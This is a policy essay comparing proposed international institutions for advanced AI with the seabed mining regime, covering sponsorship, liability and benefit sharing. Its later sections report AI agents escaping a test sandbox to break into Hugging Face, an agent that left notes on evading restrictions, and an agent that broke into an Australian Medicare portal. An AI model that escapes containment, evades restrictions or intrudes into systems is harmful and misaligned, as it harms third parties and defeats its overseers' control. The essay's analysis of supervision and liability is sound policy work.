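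Such a project would be easier to start because it would need no agreement with Washington or Beijing, but it would do nothing to slow them. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind unless the leaders paused. Abecassis and colleagues answer that the companies DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier for much less money, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of those researchers, however, have jobs with American companies that the project would have to outbid. European commitments to AI computing came to more than €20 billion, while American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

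### Buying access for those who lack it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, is one of the first detailed discussions of the subject. Several of the writers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The paper describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy, fund or develop AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. The idea is partly modelled on Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts with vaccine makers for poor countries. If the collaborative relied on existing developers, companies would keep training models as before and gain a large customer.

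States might also accept stricter rules or limits on military AI in return for membership and the access it brings. But a model with many uses can usually be used for harm too, so distributing it widely could spread the danger. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that accept common rules. They also doubt that access alone would do much for countries that lack the schools, infrastructure and local firms to use it. A separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, so the body that distributed AI would not also police it.

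An access body could also serve researchers. Chatham House, a British policy institute, reports an argument that a CERN-like institution should not build its own systems but could negotiate access to companies' models so that scientists could compare their safety and reliability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants an American-led forum to set standards and make the technology available to the countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Such a forum would leave his company free to train models, and its terms could also determine which countries received them.

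### Private companies with owners around the world

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, private companies, rather than a new laboratory, would train the models. Their host government would regulate them, and people and governments everywhere could buy their shares. He calls this "basically the status quo", improved by wider ownership and stronger guarantees against nationalisation. The arrangement could involve one company or several. If there were only one, the host government could help the company to buy up its competitors and make it harder for others to get chips.

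Foreign investors would need to trust the host government, so he suggests public pledges, treaties and data centres in several countries. Several foreign governments acting together might be able to switch off the computers if the United States broke its promises. In return, rival powers could own part of the company instead of racing or sabotaging it. He doesn't expect this to make China give up its own projects today.

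His argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Ownership of the world's shares scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, so the stock market is slightly fairer than nationalisation on this measure.

The comparison is less favourable to Bostrom's model than it appears. He allows for classes of shares with different voting rights, which in his illustration carry one, ten or 1,000 votes. If a company issued 90 shares with one vote each, nine with ten votes and one with 1,000, the owner of that last share would receive 1 per cent of the profits and cast about 85 per cent of the votes. Nationalisation is also not the only alternative to his model. The Intelsat plan would give part of its profits to countries whose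 people could never afford to invest, whereas Bostrom relies on taxes, charities and government funds to reach them. Wide ownership would also greatly enrich the companies' founders and early investors, whom critics may blame for starting a dangerous race.

Bostrom's case against an international organisation is mainly practical. A treaty takes years to negotiate, while company law already exists. Private investors could supply money that governments might not. Existing companies would rather build AGI themselves than work under contract, and employing staff from many countries would make it harder to keep the models secret. He admits that a company pays most of its taxes where it is based, and that other countries may see a public body as more legitimate. He also admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, and suggests placing officials inside the company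 or creating a board to monitor it continuously.

### Who would supervise, and who would pay for harm

To enforce more than voluntary rules, all these plans except Bostrom's and that of Abecassis and colleagues need a way to check what a developer does with its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the proposals of Belfield, Ho and others depend on tools that are not yet good enough, including chips that record their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Until such tools work, supervisors would have to rely more on inspections, company records and the few firms that make advanced chips.

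Liability gets much less attention. Neither Forethought nor Ho and colleagues propose a rule, and Belfield deliberately sets the subject aside. Suppose the Intelsat-style project trained a model that criminals in another country used to shut down hospitals. The contractor could say it had built what the project ordered. The project might claim immunity from lawsuits, as Chatham House notes that CERN's founding treaty gives CERN the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, and the project's treaty might do the same. Member governments could answer that the project was a separate legal body. Unless the project's treaty named someone who must pay, the hospitals might recover nothing.

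Victims would have a clearer defendant under Open Global Investment, because the company would be subject to the law of its host country. But foreign victims might have to sue there, and shareholders normally risk only what they have invested. If the damage exceeded the company's assets and insurance, the rest would go unpaid unless a government paid it.

| Question | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership (Belfield) | Bridge-power partnership | Frontier AI Collaborative | Open Global Investment |
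|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may private developers still do? | Work as contractors; train large models outside only with approval, if at all | Train under national regulation, until the partnership absorbs their projects | Carry on as now | Carry on, and sell access to the Collaborative | Train the models, as one company or several |
| Who trains the models? | Companies under contract to the project | The partnership, with regulated companies at first | The partnership | Mostly existing companies; perhaps the Collaborative | Private companies |
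| Who supervises? | The project's member states, by weighted vote | National regulators, monitored by an international agency | The member states jointly | A separate governance organisation | The host government |
| Who is liable for harm? | No rule | No rule | Depends on members' law and the founding treaty | No rule | The company, under host-country law |
| Who benefits? | Shareholders; 10 per cent for countries in good standing | Partners, perhaps in tiers; other monitored states can buy chips | Member states, through assured access | Countries and groups that the market serves badly | Shareholders worldwide, and the host country through taxes |
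| What happens to a state that stays out? | Access and a small share if it trains no frontier models; otherwise no AI trade | No large supply of advanced chips if it refuses monitoring | Dependency on foreign AI, or weakness without it | It may lose access if it rejects common rules | It can still buy shares and regulate AI at home, but the host may restrict exports |

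## What the seabed regime suggests for AI, and where the comparison fails

Writers on AI governance usually look for precedents outside the seabed regime. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. The China-based World Internet Conference's report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the Convention among its models for AI, but under shipping and aviation.

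In legal writing, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion to AI. Two other works defend ideas that resemble common heritage. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that everyone probably has a claim to benefit from AI and that nobody has a moral claim to exclusive benefit, though developers deserve a fair return. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats training data, model weights and pooled computing power as commons, resources that the people who produce and depend on them can manage together.

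None of these works draws the five inferences below, though *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) anticipates parts of the last two in its study of trade, climate and other treaties. All five rest on a single regime under which no one has yet mined, so they are hypotheses to test. Such comparisons can still be useful because, as Hatz points out, a precedent can show what is unlikely to work even when the two technologies differ a great deal.

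### A public laboratory that needs its rivals

First, the seabed regime suggests that a public operator may never start if it depends on its private rivals for money and technology. The Enterprise was to get its sites, loans and technology from the states and companies that would compete with it, and after 1994 it kept only its claim to the sites. In May 2026 it had two staff members, while 21 contractors held exploration contracts. This difference is better evidence than the Enterprise's failure to mine, because nobody else has mined either. The contractors had no income from minerals, but their owners were willing to pay for ships and surveys.

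An international AI laboratory could begin in the same position. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* calls for an endowment of at least $15 billion, mostly from project finance, which is lending repaid from a project's future income. AI companies would contribute staff, skills and intellectual property. But Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading computing cluster to cost $20.6 billion in 2028, so $15 billion would not buy one. Lenders would want evidence that the laboratory could produce a competitive model, and to do that it would need engineers from its competitors. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and thinks governments might struggle to put that much into one project.

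A company in this position can argue about the price, send its less experienced staff or wait for clearer rules instead of refusing, while the laboratory falls further behind each month.

Intelsat is a strong counterexample, because it succeeded although it depended on American money and an American company, COMSAT. But the US government wanted the system and COMSAT helped run it, whereas the Enterprise's largest prospective lenders had objected to it from the start. Dependence is therefore most dangerous when those who control the money and technology would gain nothing from the operator's success. An international AI laboratory would be closer to Intelsat if it paid companies to build its models, and closer to the Enterprise if it competed with them. In either case, its founders would be safer securing contracts for money, chips and staff before the treaty takes effect than relying on a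 promise of help afterwards.

### A reserved share that changes hands

Seven contractors are exploring seabed that the Convention reserved for the Enterprise and developing states. Foreign companies own or have joined five of them, usually after finding a government that was entitled to the area. This suggests that a reserved share of computing power or model access could reach private firms in the same way.

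Suppose an AI treaty reserves a tenth of a laboratory's 100,000 chips for countries without AI developers, and a small country receives 500. Running all year, they provide 4.38 million chip-hours. A foreign firm opens a subsidiary in the country and buys the time for $1 an hour, half the market price. The government earns about $4.4 million a year, and the firm saves the same amount. The country's researchers get nothing unless the government spends some of the money on them. The deal is much easier to arrange than a seabed contract because the firm needs only an account with the laboratory, while seabed mining requires a ship.

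Still, the government in this example may have made a sensible choice. If the country has few engineers who could use 500 chips, any time it didn't sell would be wasted. Whether the sale defeats the treaty depends on what the reserved share is for. If it is meant to raise money, governments could receive dividends instead, as they would from the equity that Forethought's plan sets aside for countries in good standing. If it is meant to build skills, the treaty would have to restrict resale and require countries to disclose who is using the chips.

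Access to a model is harder to divert than computing time, because the provider runs the model and can see which accounts use it and for what. The Authority cannot observe a contractor's parent company in the same way. But a provider that earns money from each account has little reason to ask who controls it.

### States that answer for private firms

Under Article 139 of the Convention, companies do the mining and governments are responsible for how well they supervise those companies. The third inference is that an AI treaty could divide responsibility the same way, without moving control of AI from firms to states. A developer's home state would pass a law, inspect the developer and answer to other states for its own failures. The developer would keep its shareholders, staff and models. An international laboratory could exist alongside the developer, but the rules would not depend on one.

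Some of this duty may exist already. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, describe a patchwork of obligations to protect others from harm online rather than one general rule. Schmid and Erceiş (2023) explain that such obligations require legislation, infrastructure, trained staff and other measures to be in place in advance, and they find obligations of this kind in human rights, environmental, economic and disarmament law. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* covers the period before a military uses an AI system, when a state can already be responsible for failing to ensure that the system complies with international law.

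According to Just Security, an online law journal, the duty to take care "arguably" applies to states that allow companies to develop AI agents on their territory. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps and using tools such as a web browser. The duty would cover harm to companies and individuals abroad, whether the agent malfunctioned or someone misused it.

Druzin and colleagues make the most ambitious case, relying on the 2011 opinion. In that opinion, the Chamber treated precaution as part of a sponsor's due diligence and saw a trend towards making it part of customary law. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is now a general principle that reaches beyond the environment, and that experts' warnings about AI are serious enough to trigger it. Combined with the right to life in human rights law, they argue, the principle would oblige states to regulate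 AI that might cause human extinction. They also find it logical to make developers prove their products safe, because developers hold most of the information.

Several steps in this argument are open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues themselves cite much of the contrary authority. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst limits the principle to environmental matters. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof. The 2011 opinion also interpreted regulations that require precaution by name and a treaty that makes sponsoring states responsible for companies. No AI treaty contains comparable provisions, so a claimant would have to rely on customary law alone. This weakens the claim that states already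 owe the duty, but it is a good reason to write the duty into a treaty.

A harder objection is that sponsoring states may not be held accountable in practice. No claimant has yet tested a sponsor's liability before the Chamber. Nauru supported its contractor against the Authority's inquiry, and a government that regards an AI company as a national asset would have even more reason to protect it. Without an international body that has the right to inspect the supervisors, as Belfield proposes, sponsorship would rely on each government to judge itself.

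### Lenient sponsors and distant parents

The fourth inference is that firms will look for lenient sponsors unless duties are equal and regulators trace control to the parent company. The Chamber cited this risk in 2011 when it held rich and poor sponsors to the same rules. There is less evidence that firms have done this than the warning suggests. The Metals Company works through Nauru and Tonga, which had no seabed mining laws when its subsidiaries signed their contracts. But only developing states could offer access to the reserved areas, which explains the choice at least as well. The case for tracing control to the parent company is clearer. When the American applications appeared, the Authority could question the two subsidiaries but had no contract with the firm that directed them.

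An AI developer could have its headquarters in one country, train a model through a subsidiary in a second and rent a data centre in a third. If only registration counted, the second country would be the only sponsor, and it might have few officials and no power over the engineers or the computers. The Convention's rule on effective control would add the parent company's country. An AI treaty should also include the country that hosts the data centre, since it can send inspectors there and cut off the power.

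The main reason to doubt the inference is that the largest developers cannot move easily. They need huge amounts of electricity, thousands of advanced chips and specialists who may not want to relocate, and few lenient countries can offer all of these. Leniency might matter more to smaller developers and to companies that run finished models, because both need far less. Cihon and colleagues also note that choosing between regulators can be beneficial. A developer might seek out a strict regulator because customers trust its approval.

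Equal duties under an AI regime would burden small states more relative to their size, as they do under the seabed regime. This disparity would be easier to defend for AI, because the Convention promised developing countries a part in seabed mining and no treaty promises them an AI developer.

### A leading state outside the treaty

The fifth inference is that a leading state outside the treaty gives its firms a way around it. The United States never joined the Convention, and a Canadian company has applied through an American subsidiary to mine under American law. The NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore sees a risk that national licensing will operate in parallel with the treaty system. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, is concerned about the Authority's position. Seaver Wang, who favours an international system with high environmental standards, thinks its members should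 remember that they always compete with the option of acting alone.

The United States and China could leave an AI treaty more easily. The Metals Company depends on a ship and engineers from treaty countries, whereas American AI companies have their models, staff and largest customers at home. Their main weakness is hardware. Forethought suggests that the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could threaten to withhold them, or close their markets to AI products, if Washington refused to share control of an international project, but it acknowledges that many such threats look unlikely today. Carrying them out would also hurt the countries that made them, since American companies are among the biggest buyers of chips.

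The two governments may agree more about AI than this implies, but agreement about a problem is a poor guide to whether a state will accept binding rules. The United States voted for the common heritage declaration in 1970 and against the Convention in 1982. On AI, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents from both countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and a significant part of the American material was an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked.

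Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. They point to the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which negotiators designed with few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, though American membership did not last. The 1994 Agreement removed most of what Reagan had objected to, and the Senate has still not voted on it, but it brought in Germany, Japan, Britain and France. Concessions may therefore win over middle-sized powers, which for AI include several essential suppliers of chipmaking equipment, even when the leading state stays out.

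### The Hugging Face intrusion

The third inference can be tested on a real accident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to refuse to carry out an attack.

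According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI's staff found the evidence in system logs on the weekend of 18 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July.

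If a treaty had made the United States OpenAI's sponsor, with the duties the Chamber set out in 2011, the government would have needed a law covering tests inside the company, because the harm came from a test, not a product on sale. OpenAI's own safety policy would not have been enough, for the same reason that Nauru could not rely on a private agreement with its contractor. The measures would also have had to stay in force. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI standards, so a court would ask what had replaced it.

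| The sponsor's duty under the 2011 opinion | What it would have meant before the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the rules with vigilance | Inspectors check that the agents cannot leave the test environment | The agents left it and broke into Hugging Face |
| Supervise more closely as the risk grows | A separate approval when a developer makes its models more willing to attack | OpenAI reduced the models' refusals for the test |
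| Act on plausible signs of danger | The developer reports earlier escapes and suspends similar tests | An agent had already left notes on evading restrictions, according to Reuters |
| Require an assessment of likely harm | A written analysis of whom the agents could harm if they got out | The agents reached a company that had not agreed to take part |
| Give victims access to compensation | A claim in American courts that does not depend on proving intent | No court has ruled |

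The warning signs are the most important part of the test. Toner (2026) wrote *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* after the attack, so her judgment is weak evidence of what a regulator should have foreseen, though she knows OpenAI well as a former board member. The notes that Lowenstein Sandler mentions, citing Reuters, are better evidence because they date from earlier testing. If OpenAI knew of them and the government had never required it to report such things, the government would have failed to watch for plausible risks. If the law had required a report and OpenAI had concealed the notes, the government would have a good defence.

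On 18 June, before the Hugging Face test, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australia's spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal that belongs to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, so it could not have warned anyone in July. But a sponsor that required companies to review their agents' logs promptly might have learned of the intrusion before the Hugging Face test began.

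A claimant would still have to show that better supervision would have prevented the damage. Hugging Face could argue that an inspector testing how well the agents were isolated would have found the weakness that let them out. The government could reply that, by Lowenstein Sandler's account, OpenAI's own staff took roughly ten days after the escape to connect the attack to their test, even though they could read the system logs. Neither argument is obviously right, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

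### Who would pay

Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so its claim against OpenAI would mostly fall under American law. Australia is a better test of an international rule. Suppose Australia spent $10 million investigating the intrusion and rebuilding the portal. Under the 2011 approach, OpenAI would owe the $10 million if it had broken the rules. The United States would owe it only if its own failure had caused the damage.

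The most worrying gap in the seabed regime, when a contractor is bankrupt and its sponsor was careful, would matter less here because OpenAI could easily pay $10 million. The difficulty is deciding whether it did anything wrongful. A seabed contractor's contract with the Authority specifies its duties, but OpenAI had no such contract with Australia or an international body. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* quotes an Australian lawyer, Blaine Hattie, who expects a prosecutor to struggle. An agent cannot legally have intent, so the prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent, even though the agent may have acted in ways that nobody directed or foresaw. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that Britain's 1990 law on computer misuse may not cover a company that carelessly releases a dangerous system.

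Those are criminal rules, and a civil claim for carelessness might succeed where a prosecution failed. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that a rogue agent's developers and the businesses that use it could both be liable. But a victim abroad still has to find a court with power over the company. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* warns that a small state may find nobody it can easily compel.

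A treaty could fill this gap by treating unauthorised entry by an agent as the developer's own breach, whatever the developer intended. The developer would be liable without proof of carelessness, while its home state would still be liable only for poor supervision. OpenAI might object that this makes it liable for behaviour it cannot fully predict. The objection is weak when the company chose to run the test and make the models more willing to attack. It is stronger when a customer gives an ordinary agent reckless instructions, and the treaty would need to divide the loss in such cases.

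OpenAI has said that its agents affected dozens of third parties, according to Live Science. Many may have lost too little to justify suing abroad. A fund that developers paid into could settle small claims quickly. It would be easier to fill than the Authority's proposed compensation fund because AI companies already have customers.

### What the differences change

The Authority can refuse a mining contract because no state owns the Area, but no international body has a similar right over a data centre in Texas. Only one of the elements of common heritage that Pecoraro and Shah list, the fair redistribution of benefits, carries over easily to AI. The argument for extending the ban on appropriation is strongest for training data, which millions of people wrote and were never asked to give up, and much weaker for chips that a company bought.

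The location of AI data centres nevertheless strengthens the argument for sponsorship. American inspectors can drive to a data centre, while Nauru's officials would have to supervise machines five kilometres under the Pacific. Location also reduces the risk of lenient sponsors, at least for frontier training, because few countries could host it. Regulators would still need to trace control to the parent company, because a developer can spread one project over several countries.

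But a treaty body that does not control access to a resource has little to offer in return for compliance. Seabed contractors accept the Authority's rules because they want exclusive rights that other members will respect. AI developers already own their models, so an AI treaty would have to offer something else, such as advanced chips or entry to members' markets. A state that makes its own chips and has a large domestic market could do without both. The inference about exit therefore holds more strongly for AI than for the seabed.

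AI companies already earn money, whereas diplomats argued over seabed royalties for decades before there was any revenue to divide, so almost no one lost much by waiting. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed using a similar period in AI's development, while enormous profits were still unlikely, to have companies promise to give away part of any that came. They would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's economic output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on profits above that. In a world economy of $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profits would owe 1 per cent of the $80 billion above the $120 billion threshold, or $800 million.

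The seabed record is a reason to be wary of early promises. The 1982 royalty rates were dropped before the first mine opened, because states that disliked the whole bargain stayed out until others rewrote it. The Windfall Clause would be easier to join, since one company could sign it alone. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that signatories might find ways around it, and they want signatories to remain competitive with companies that do not sign. The concern about competitiveness is another form of the exit problem, with rival companies in place of rival jurisdictions.

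A more serious difference is how quickly AI changes. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto climate protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. The Council still had no mining regulations five years after Nauru invoked the two-year rule, but the delay did not harm the nodules. An AI treaty that took as long would regulate systems no longer in use. Sponsorship could start sooner than an international laboratory, because governments can pass and enforce national laws before they agree on common ones.

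Harm from AI can also cross borders in minutes, as the Australian case showed. A seabed sponsor might stop a polluting mine after a few weeks and still prevent most of the damage. An AI agent may have done all its damage before anyone notices, so rules on isolation, monitoring and prompt warning matter more than the threat of a later claim. But agents can leave detailed logs, which might make the cause easier to trace than that of a sediment cloud, if the law gives victims access to them.

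The lack of a site affects the reserved share most. Nodules that nobody collects this year will still be there in 2050, so the Enterprise's areas kept much of their value while it waited for a partner. Unused computing time is lost, and a chip may be outdated within a few years. If a treaty reserved computing power for a laboratory without engineers, the computing time would expire before the laboratory could use it. Someone else would have to use it in the meantime, most likely the companies that already know how. The inference about reserved shares therefore holds for computing power. It largely fails for dividends, which a government can receive without a partner, and it is doubtful for model access, where diversion can at least leave a trace.

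The inference about public operators holds only for a laboratory that competes with the companies it depends on. A late start would harm such a laboratory more than it harmed the Enterprise, which still has nodules to mine, because the laboratory would have to catch up with companies that had kept training models in the meantime.
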